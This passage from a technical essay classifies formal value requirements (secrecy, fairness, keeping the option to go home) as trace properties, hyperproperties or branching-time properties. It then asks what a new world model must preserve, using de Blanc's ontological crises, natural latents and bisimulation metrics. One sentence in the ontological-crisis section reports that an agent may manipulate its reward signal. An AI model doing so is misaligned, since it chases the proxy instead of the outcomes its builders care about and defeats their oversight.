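Clarkson and Schneider define access control as the rule that whoever requests an operation must have the right to it, so a single log showing a receptionist opening a forbidden file proves a violation. Explicit secrecy is in the same class because it concerns only the combined effect of the steps in one run. If the log lists those steps, an auditor can work out what they would do to any other data.

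The answer to one classification question can settle another. If a single trace is always enough to prove a violation, the verdict depends only on which traces the system has, and removing traces cannot create a violation. If a requirement depends on probabilities, swapping one system for another with the same traces can change the verdict, because the two systems can produce those traces with different probabilities.

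BNDC gets a "no" under removal because removing a possible behaviour can create a leak. Take the billing machine that a doctor can stop with a secret command, and suppose that it can also break down by itself at any time. It satisfies BNDC, because the front desk can't learn anything about the doctors from a stopped machine. If an engineer repairs the fault, only the secret command can stop the machine, so the front desk can again infer that a doctor used it.

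The limit on the penalty for lost options fails the swap but is not a branching-time property, because bisimilar models can have different penalties.

### One name, several classes

A clinic that promises "privacy" could mean any of nine requirements in the table. A single log can show that access control was violated, but no number of finite logs can show this for generalized noninterference. The promise therefore cannot be classified, or even tested, until the clinic chooses one of the requirements.

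Clarkson and Schneider similarly conclude that their classification is independent of the traditional division of computer security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, availability can mean a maximum response time in every run, which is a trace property, or a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which is not.

Even a small change in a definition can change how a property is classified. Suppose the billing program never finishes for one particular diagnosis. One version of noninterference ignores such failures and compares final results only when both runs finish, so two finite logs can prove a violation. A stricter version also forbids one run to finish while the other goes on forever. In Clarkson and Schneider's formulas, this only changes an "or" to an "and". But finite logs can't prove every violation of the stricter version, because a program that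 seems stuck might finish at the next step, so it isn't hypersafety. It isn't hyperliveness either, since adding more runs can't repair two finished runs with conflicting bills.

One policy can combine classes. Clarkson and Schneider describe a medical system that must keep records confidential and eventually notify patients whenever somebody accesses their records. If confidentiality means observational determinism, two finite logs can show a breach of confidentiality, but no finite log can show a breach of the notification requirement, because the notice may still come. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty splits into a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty, so an auditor can at least ask which part of a policy finite logs could refute.

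### Putting more into the labels

Every "no" in the swap column depends on what the labels leave out. When Clarkson and Schneider record a system's states and step labels in its traces, the trace set is enough to rebuild the system. They define BNDC as the set of all trace sets that encode a system satisfying BNDC, which makes it a hyperproperty even though it still uses bisimulation.

They treat a secrecy condition by Boudol and Castellani similarly. Each state consists of the contents of memory and the part of the program that has yet to run, so one can work out every possible continuation from it. An ordinary trace lacks this information.

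The same device works for the scheduler. Let the labels record the order to which the committed scheduler has bound itself, and write "none" for the free scheduler, which has no plan. The two systems are then no longer trace equivalent, and HyperLTL can tell them apart:

∀π. ∀π′. G(plan_π ↔ plan_π′) → G(out_π ↔ out_π′)

In the committed system, any two runs with the same plan have the same outputs. In the free system, all runs have the plan "none", but their outputs differ, so the formula is false. The requirement is now a form of observational determinism in which the plan replaces the public input. For the trap, the label "trapped" similarly lets us tell from the history when home is out of reach.

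Probabilities can go into the labels too. Clarkson and Schneider let each state record the odds of every next state, after which probabilistic noninterference is a hyperproperty. Whether it is a safety hyperproperty depends on the number of states. With finitely many, a finite set of finite traces contains all the odds needed to prove a violation. With infinitely many, any finite set may omit states that would have balanced the odds. Two published versions of the requirement differ on just this point. (Broome's reply to Diamond also puts chances on the record, by treating "after a fair toss" as part of the outcome.)

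The recipe for BNDC works for any requirement, so a modeller who puts everything into the labels turns every requirement into a hyperproperty. Even "the system has exactly two states" becomes one, because one can count the states in the traces. The classification then no longer separates one requirement from another.

Suppose we go further and let every label carry the system's whole tree. An inspector can then read everything the system can do from the first label of a single trace and check whether the bills depend on the diagnoses, so noninterference becomes a trace property. The earlier proof that secrecy is not a trace property merged two harmless one-trace systems into a leaky one. That proof no longer works because the merged system has a different tree and therefore different labels.

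Labels that contain the whole tree also make the idea of evidence meaningless. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who watches a system from outside and can restart it at any time. They reject one definition of an observation because it would record which choices the system does not have, and this observer sees only what the system does. A label with the whole tree would record those missing choices too. The claim that two logs can prove a violation is useful to an auditor only if someone could actually keep those logs.

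The labels should therefore depend on who has to judge the system and what they can find out. A building inspector can examine the lock, so the inspector's labels should include the state of the door, but the labels for a camera that films only the chairs should not. For secrecy, the scheduler's plan must not count as something the public sees, even though it helps the modeller to judge the system.

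### When the labels fix the next state

Some systems need no extra labels, because their existing labels determine which state the system is in. In a *deterministic* system, no state has two different next states with the same label. In *Determinism → (Event Structure Isomorphism = Step Sequence Equivalence)*, Vaandrager gives the corresponding definition for systems with named actions and says it is well known that trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide when such systems are deterministic.

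To prove this for systems with labelled states, let X and Y be deterministic and trace equivalent. We match a state s of X with a state t of Y whenever some finite sequence w of labels leads from the start of X to s and from the start of Y to t.

1. Matched states have the same label, namely the last one in w.
2. Suppose X can step from s to a state s′ with label a. Then w followed by a is the beginning of a trace of X, because every state has a next one and the run can go on for ever.
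3. X and Y have the same traces, so some path of Y also begins with w followed by a.
4. Y is deterministic, so only one of its states can come at the end of w, and that state is t. The path must therefore step from t to some state t′ with label a.
5. The sequence w followed by a leads to both s′ and t′, so they match.

The same argument works with X and Y exchanged. The matching is a bisimulation, and it includes the two starting states because the sequence with only the first label leads to both.

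Both systems have to be deterministic. Waiting room A is deterministic because its two possible next states have different labels. Waiting room B is not, because a person who is waiting can move to either of two states labelled "waiting", one of which is the trap. The schedulers differ in the same way. In the free system the labels always determine the next state, but the committed system can move from the start to either of two states labelled "P1 next", which have different plans.

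Engelfriet (1985) proved a more general result, stated in the paper's title: *Determinacy → (observation equivalence = trace equivalence)*. Observation equivalence is a close relative of bisimilarity. A process is *determinate* if all the states that the same experiment can lead to are equivalent to each other. Waiting room C, in which home has two rooms, is a simple case. The label "home" does not show which room the person is in, but the same behaviour is possible from either.

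Among deterministic systems, then, there are no distinctively branching-time properties, because any requirement that has the same truth value for bisimilar systems also has the same truth value for trace-equivalent ones. The history determines the state, so "possible from the history" and "possible from the state" are equivalent.

Determinism can also make other versions equivalent. Suppose a machine's public and secret inputs together fix its outputs, and every secret can occur with every public input. The combined run that generalized noninterference requires is then the only run with those inputs, so its output must be the same as with the other secret. Observational determinism requires the same thing, so the two versions now agree, although they disagree about random receipt numbers. Individual fairness also becomes simpler if the bank's rule involves no chance. Any two applicants who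 are less than 1 apart must get the same answer, so two logs are enough to prove a violation, without any probabilities.

Restricting the model to deterministic systems weakens the guarantee that refinement preserves a safety hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider note that a safety hyperproperty for a restricted kind of system may be subset-closed only within that kind. The 1982 noninterference policy is an example. If a deterministic machine must answer every possible series of commands, it has exactly one trace for each series. Removing any trace leaves a series without an answer, so the result is no longer such a machine and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

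### The servant with a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom requires the absence of domination, not just of interference. On his view, a servant whose master could stop him from going out at any time, but never does, is still not free, because he can go out only as long as the master is willing.

Whether a model shows this depends on which paths it includes. Because the master never interferes, a model that includes only the steps he would really take is identical to the model of a person without a master. No requirement of any class can then distinguish the two situations.

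If we instead include every step that the master has the power to take, some traces contain the label "stopped", so the trace property "nobody stops the servant" is false, although it was true in the first model. The choice of paths changes whether the property holds, but not its classification as a trace property. AG EF out may be true in both models, because even after the master has stopped the servant, there can be a path on which he relents.

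Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics*, describe a logic in which a formula can refer to two ranges of traces. Some of its quantifiers range over the traces of the system, as in HyperLTL, and others over all possible sequences of labels. With π ranging over all sequences, we could write Pettit's requirement as

∀π. powers(π) → G ¬stopped_π

where powers(π) stands for a description of what the master's position allows. The formula does not refer to the system's own traces, so the master's kindness cannot affect the verdict. That fits Pettit's view well.

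The hard part is specifying the master's powers. A strong passer-by could stop the servant too, and if physical ability were enough, nearly everyone would dominate everyone else. We might count only the steps that law and custom let the master take with impunity, but that standard has to come from outside the logic. Someone who cares only about the likelihood of interference would reject the formula and limit the probability of "stopped" instead, which would put the requirement with equal chances and differential privacy. The two versions of empowerment differ over the same choice, because one uses the patient's actual habits and the other everything the patient could do.

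Chalupa and colleagues show that the choice matters for secrecy too. For example, a clinic that accepts only asthma patients and prints the diagnosis on every bill satisfies generalized noninterference, because its trace set contains just one secret. Chalupa and colleagues also give a stricter version, in which the secret may come from any possible sequence, whether or not the system accepts it. The clinic violates this version because it has no run in which a patient with flu gets a bill marked "asthma". A clinic that charges everyone a flat fee but turns flu patients away would also violate it, because the stricter version requires the system to accept every possible secret.

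### Are differences in branching real?

All these choices affect whether a model shows a difference in branching. Some computer scientists doubt that such differences matter in the first place.

One way to defend branching-time distinctions is to describe an experiment that reveals them. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum*, orders eleven ways of comparing systems, from trace equivalence, which equates the most systems, to bisimilarity, which equates the fewest. He explains several of them through experiments on a machine in a closed box.

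- The *trace machine* has a display with the name of the current action. If the machine halts after an action, the name stays on the display, so an observer can't tell whether the action is still going on.
- The *completed trace machine* has a display that goes blank when the machine can do nothing more. It reveals the difference between a machine that always performs a and then b and one that may stop after a.
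- The *failure machine* also has a switch for each action, with which the observer can block it. A blank display now shows that the machine refuses all the actions that are still free.

We can put the waiting rooms into these boxes by treating "wait" and "go home" as actions. The first two machines reveal no difference between the rooms, because both rooms allow endless waiting and the display never goes blank. With the third machine, the observer lets the person wait once and then blocks "wait". In room A the person then goes home, but in room B the display may go blank, because the person may be in the trap and unable to leave.

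A refusal concerns only the next action, so it may not reveal a trap with several rooms that the person can move between. *Impossible futures*, a kind of observation defined in *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* (2021), can reveal such a trap. The observer records a sequence of actions and a set of longer continuations, none of which is possible afterwards. In a system with n states, home is unreachable from a state exactly when every sequence of up to n actions that ends at home is impossible from that state. Judging AG EF home therefore requires a comparison finer than trace equivalence but much coarser than bisimilarity.

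This suggests sorting branching-time properties more finely by repeating the swap test with other equivalences. Logics provide a matching scale, since researchers have found a characterizing logic for each of van Glabbeek's equivalences, as Aceto, Della Monica and colleagues (2019) note in *When are prime formulae characteristic?*.

Vardi (2011), in *Branching vs. Linear Time*, takes the opposite side, drawing on his work with Sumit Nain. He starts from three principles:

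1. Two processes are equivalent if no surrounding system could tell them apart.
2. The description of a process must include all relevant aspects of its behaviour.
3. Whatever is observable about a process must appear in its inputs and outputs.

Vardi argues that the first principle rules out many testing scenarios as too strong or too weak, and that the three together favour linear time. When he applies them to transducers, machines that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs, they leave only one notion of equivalence, which depends on traces.

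Vardi's argument works well for the trap. If the person's attempt to open the door is an input and the person's place is an output, room B, unlike room A, has a trace in which somebody tries the door for ever and stays in the waiting room. Van Glabbeek's observer tries the door from outside the record, whereas Vardi includes the attempt in the record, and both methods reveal the trap. Vardi's first principle still depends on possibility, however, because it concerns what any surrounding system *could* detect, even if nobody ever builds one.

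The argument also assumes that the person can always provide the input. If the staff can strap people to their chairs, then in some states the person can't make an attempt, and a description that treats attempts as always available is wrong. Vardi could reply that this description breaks his second principle. The modeller would then have to describe the straps as well, and say who controls them.

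The two schedulers are a harder case for Vardi. If the secret bit is the input and the public sees the order of the outputs, both schedulers can produce either order with either bit. A surrounding system that uses each scheduler once therefore has the same possible outcomes with both. Yet Finkbeiner and Rabe have good reason to call only one of them safe. By Vardi's second principle, the model is incomplete because it leaves out whether the scheduler can read the bit. Once the model includes that, ordinary traces may be enough.

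In an early design, though, nobody may have written the scheduler yet. The tree then contains information about which schedulers an engineer could still supply, and it would be too early to demand a complete description. The difference can also be observable in finished software. An engineer could save the machine's full state just before process 1 runs and restart from it many times, which nobody can do with a patient in a waiting room. The committed scheduler would produce the same order every time, so two different orders would prove that the choice was still open.

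Van Glabbeek thinks that the right equivalence depends on a system's surroundings and on what its users care about, and that theorists should work out which equivalence suits which purpose. This seems the better view for values. Vardi's second principle is still good advice for anyone who can follow it, because a trace that records attempts to leave is easier to check than a tree. But following it requires the modeller to know already which aspects of behaviour are relevant, and people often disagree about this when the value is privacy, fairness or open options.

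## What a new model of the world must preserve

Anyone who defines a value formally has to use some model of the world, and a better model may later replace it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the resulting problem an *ontological crisis*. An agent's goal refers to states of its old model, and the new model may not contain them. In one of his examples, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case it would no longer know what its goal refers to.

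Defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives avoids the problem, because the possible sequences of perceptions stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about the changes it makes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for these changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. Perceptions are also not enough for a value like "the patient can still get home", since the trap looks the same as the waiting room.

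### Translating a goal state by state

At each step in de Blanc's models, the agent acts, the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent makes an observation that depends on that state. He looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

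To find φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly the new model's prediction. A state and its translation should also lead to similar observations. A computer then searches for the two maps with the smallest total error.

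De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four cells and then learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. As a result, only the right end has a utility of 1, which is what most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that large models would require too much computation.

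The method also has a problem with open options. Suppose the old model is waiting room A and the new one is waiting room B, which has the trap. The only old state that looks like the trap is "waiting", so the search is likely to match the two, giving the trap the utility of waiting.

We can avoid this by translating the requirement instead of the utilities. The requirement "from every state, some path leads home" mentions only home, so once we know which states of the new model count as home, we can check it from scratch, and we will find the trap. This works only if the new model contains a separate state for the trap, so we need to know how closely a new model must match the world.

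### Models that make the same predictions

A natural test of a model is whether it makes the right predictions. *Markov chains* are systems in which every step has a fixed probability. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) calls two Markov chains trace equivalent if every finite sequence of labels has the same probability in both. Every event then has the same probability in both, including events that concern infinite traces, such as eventually getting home. We have so far used "trace equivalent" to mean only that the same traces are possible, so we will say that models meeting this stricter condition *make the same predictions*. The stricter condition is easier to check, and *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2024) notes that an algorithm can do so in polynomial time.

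If two finite models make the same predictions, many requirements carry over from one to the other:

- Requirements on the probabilities of traces carry over directly. These include limits on the mean response time, equal chances of the kidney and group parity.
- Hyperproperties, including "home is always possible from the history", carry over because the trace sets are the same. In a finite model, a trace is possible exactly when all its finite beginnings are, and a beginning is possible exactly when its probability is above zero.

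Counterfactual fairness may not carry over, because the two versions of the employers produced the same data but led to different verdicts on the lender. Requirements about cases that never occur may not carry over either. If no flu patient ever comes to the clinic, two models can make the same predictions and still differ on what such a patient would pay.

The waiting-room example no longer shows that branching-time properties may fail to carry over. Suppose a person in A stays or goes home with probability 1/2 each, while a person in B stays with probability 1/2, goes home with probability 1/4 and enters the trap with probability 1/4. The probability of waiting for ever is 0 in A and 1/2 in B, because home and the trap are equally likely in B. Changing these numbers doesn't remove the difference, since any fixed positive chance of going home makes the probability of endless waiting 0 in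 A, and any positive chance of entering the trap makes it positive in B.

### A corridor with a hidden coin toss

A different pair of models shows the problem. A person walks through a corridor to either a garden or a vault, where they stay forever. A coin toss decides which.

| Model | State | Label | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late toss | entrance | entrance | corridor |
| Late toss | corridor | corridor | garden (1/2) or vault (1/2) |
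| Early toss | entrance | entrance | corridor 1 (1/2) or corridor 2 (1/2) |
| Early toss | corridor 1 | corridor | garden |
| Early toss | corridor 2 | corridor | vault |

Both models predict "entrance, corridor, garden" half the time and "entrance, corridor, vault" the other half, so no number of recorded walks can show which model is right. But "the garden is still possible from the corridor" is true in the late-toss model and false in the early-toss model, where someone in corridor 2 can only reach the vault.

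In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which a hidden variable, such as which corridor the person is in, must carry over to a new model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one observation from the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers exactly when X₁ and X₂ each reveal the value of hers on their own. This condition is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable.

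One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any part of the gas reveals the temperature, because it is the same throughout, and distant parts are otherwise independent. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal. But suppose X₁ is what the person sees in the corridor and X₂ is where they end up. Only X₂ reveals which corridor they were in, so another model with the same predictions may leave that variable out, as the late-toss model does. If corridor 1 had a red carpet and corridor 2 a blue one, both observations would reveal the corridor, and Bob's variable would have to contain that information.

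*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls natural latents a first answer to whether models with identical predictions must have translatable variables. The natural latents theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so an agent would still have to find it.

Some learning methods define states by their predictions, so they cannot represent an early toss. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) groups histories that lead to the same predictions into one state. Everyone in the corridor has the same history, "entrance, corridor", so such a learner would build the late-toss model even if the toss comes early, with a single corridor state from which the garden has a probability of 1/2.

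Applied to waiting room B, this method would produce a model without a trap in which the chance of going home at the next step falls from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. The chance falls because somebody who has waited a long time is probably in the trap. This model makes exactly the same predictions as B, although it needs infinitely many states. Home can be reached from every one of its states, because each state only summarizes the history.

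### Predictions for each action

Suppose the person in the corridor can now choose between two doors at the end, marked "garden" and "vault". In the honest model, each door leads where its sign says. In the rigged model, a coin toss at the entrance decides where both doors lead. If the person picks a door at random and we record only the places, both models predict the garden half the time. But if the person takes the garden door, the honest model predicts the garden with certainty, while the rigged model predicts it only half the time.

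*Predictive state representations* are models built from questions like this. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, describe a system's state by predicting the outcomes of experiments that somebody could do in it. An experiment, or *test*, is a sequence of actions and observations. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) defines its probability as the probability of the observations if the agent takes those actions after a given history. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) points out that the actions are interventions, not observations, so the test's probability describes what would happen if the agent took the garden door, whatever it usually does.

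If two models agree on every test, any strategy that relies only on what the agent has done and seen works equally well in both. So after a given history, the agent's best chance of reaching the garden using only that information is the same in both models.

Two models that make the same predictions can still disagree about when a chance event is settled. Suppose the garden door jams half the time, and a jammed door stays jammed. In one model, whether the door is jammed is settled when the person pushes it, and in the other it is already settled when they enter. Pushing the door succeeds half the time in both models, but in the second, a person in the corridor may already have no way of reaching the garden. Other people's decisions count as chance here too, so a guard who locked the door this morning and a guard who will decide at the last moment can lead to the same predictions.

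If nothing is random and the starting state is fixed, the agent's actions and observations determine the state. Models that agree on every test are then bisimilar, by the same argument as for deterministic systems. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) proves a result of this kind for the domains it studies.

A new way of observing can also reveal the timing. If the person can see through a keyhole whether the door is jammed, the early and late models predict different views through it. Two models that agree on every test today may therefore disagree once the agent gets a better camera. De Blanc assumes that an agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and leaves open what to do when they change.

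The best door is the same in both models, so someone who only has to choose a door can ignore when the toss happens. The timing matters to someone who promised visitors that reaching the garden would remain possible until the end of the corridor. If the toss comes at the entrance, that promise is broken for half the visitors while they are still walking.

### Models that allow too much or too little

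An inexact model can still be useful if we know in which direction it errs. Suppose it allows every trace the world can produce and perhaps some others. The world's trace set is then a subset of the model's, so any subset-closed requirement we prove in the model also holds in the world. But a possibility we find in the model may not exist in the world, because it may depend on one of the extra traces.

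A model built from the clinic's logs may instead leave out some real traces. If every trace it does contain is real, whatever is possible in the model is possible in the world. But the model could show no leak even though the world has one, because a missing trace could reveal it.

| Requirement that holds in the model | Model allows too much | Model allows too little |
|---|---|---|
| Observational determinism | holds in the world | may fail |
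| Home possible from the start | may fail | holds in the world |
| Generalized noninterference | may fail | may fail |
| Home always possible from the history | may fail | may fail |
| Home always possible from the state | may fail | may fail |

The last three requirements need a match in both directions. Each requires that for everything the system might do, something else is possible, so an extra trace in the model can supply a possibility the system doesn't have, and a missing trace can hide a case where the requirement fails. An engineer might build a model that allows too much as a precaution. This is a good way to check for leaks, but it can't show that people can always get home.

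The model and the world may also use different vocabularies. Clarkson and Schneider handle this with an *interpretation function*, which translates each detailed trace into a more abstract one. For example, if a program stores a queue in an array (a numbered list in memory), the function could translate operations on the array into operations on the queue. We can then compare the translated traces with the model's traces as before.

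### When the model drops a variable

A translation can also remove what a value is about. Suppose the clinic's new model no longer includes the diagnosis. Then no run has secret inputs, so for any two runs, the second can also serve as the combined run that generalized noninterference requires. Every system passes, even one that prints a code for the diagnosis on each bill. Noninference also becomes trivially true, because it requires only a matching run without secret inputs, and every run now matches itself.

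Observational determinism behaves differently because its formula doesn't mention the secret. If the new model still contains bills of 80 and 50 dollars after the same public start, the requirement fails, although the model no longer shows why the bills differ. But if the modeller removes the diagnosis by assuming that every patient has asthma, only the 80-dollar bill remains and the requirement holds. This model excludes the 50-dollar bill, which the real clinic can issue, so we can't infer anything about the real clinic from the result.

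The same thing can happen to other values. No lender can violate group parity in a model that doesn't record groups, and a robot isn't penalized for using the trap if its model merges the trap with the waiting room. One precaution is to describe a system that clearly violates the value, such as a clinic that prints every diagnosis, and translate it into the new model. If the translated system satisfies the value, the model has lost information needed to judge that value.

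### Exact and approximate bisimulation

A bisimulation between the old model and the new one prevents these losses, as long as the labels include everything the value mentions. Bisimilar systems satisfy the same HyperCTL\* formulas, so a bisimulation preserves open options and secrecy that depends on timing. When steps have probabilities, matched states must also have the same total probability of moving into each group of matched states. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) note in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that this condition preserves all state formulas in PCTL\*, a probabilistic relative of CTL\*. The corridor models fail the condition because the late-toss corridor leads to the garden with probability 1/2, while corridors 1 and 2 lead there with probabilities 1 and 0.

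Requiring bisimilarity is often too strict in practice. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) points out that the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments or estimates, and that a tiny change in one of them can destroy a bisimulation. If an agent revises the chance that a door jams from 0.5 to 0.501, its old and new models may no longer be bisimilar. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adds that bisimulation compares states under all actions, including those so bad that no sensible agent would take them. It also matches actions by name, even if actions with the same name have different effects in different states.

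An *ε-bisimulation* is an approximate version of bisimulation that allows small differences in probability. Matched states have the same label, and if one of them moves into a set of states with probability p, the other moves into states that match that set with probability at least p − ε. The probabilities of an event that depends only on the first k steps then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.63 for 100.

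Without a time limit, there may be no useful bound. Spork and colleagues give an example of three states that match each other for any positive ε and yet reach a goal with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. In the waiting room, for example, suppose a person in the ordinary waiting state goes home with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise stays. The ordinary state and the trap then match with ε = 0.01, because their chances of going home at the next step differ by 0.01. But the person eventually gets home with probability 1 from the ordinary state and never does from the trap, so the approximation does not distinguish an outcome that takes a long time from one that is impossible.

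Giving all states from which the goal is unreachable their own label, such as "trapped" in waiting room B, fixes this. The trap then no longer matches the ordinary waiting state. For states that still match, the probabilities of ever reaching the goal differ by at most ε times the average number of steps until the person reaches either the goal or a trapped state. With ε = 0.01 and an average of 20 steps, the difference is at most 0.2.

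Small errors can also add up over several changes of model. If state s matches t and t matches u, each with ε = 0.01, we know only that s matches u with ε = 0.02. After a hundred such changes, ε reaches 1 and the guarantee is worthless.

Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a distance between states. For each action, they combine the difference in immediate reward with the difference in where the action leads, and the distance is the largest of these totals. In their main version, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount γ, the best achievable values of two states differ by at most the distance between them divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, states at a distance of 0.02 differ in value by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 10.

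This distance captures only differences that affect reward. If every state has the same reward, all distances are 0, whatever options the states offer. Even a reward for being at home may not separate states enough to prevent a bad merge. Suppose the person gets 1 for each step at home and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9 and the same 0.01 chance of going home. The ordinary waiting state and the trap are then only about 0.08 apart, so an engineer who merges all states within 0.1 of each other would merge these two. To preserve the option of going home, the engineer should first find the states from which home is unreachable and never merge them with the others.
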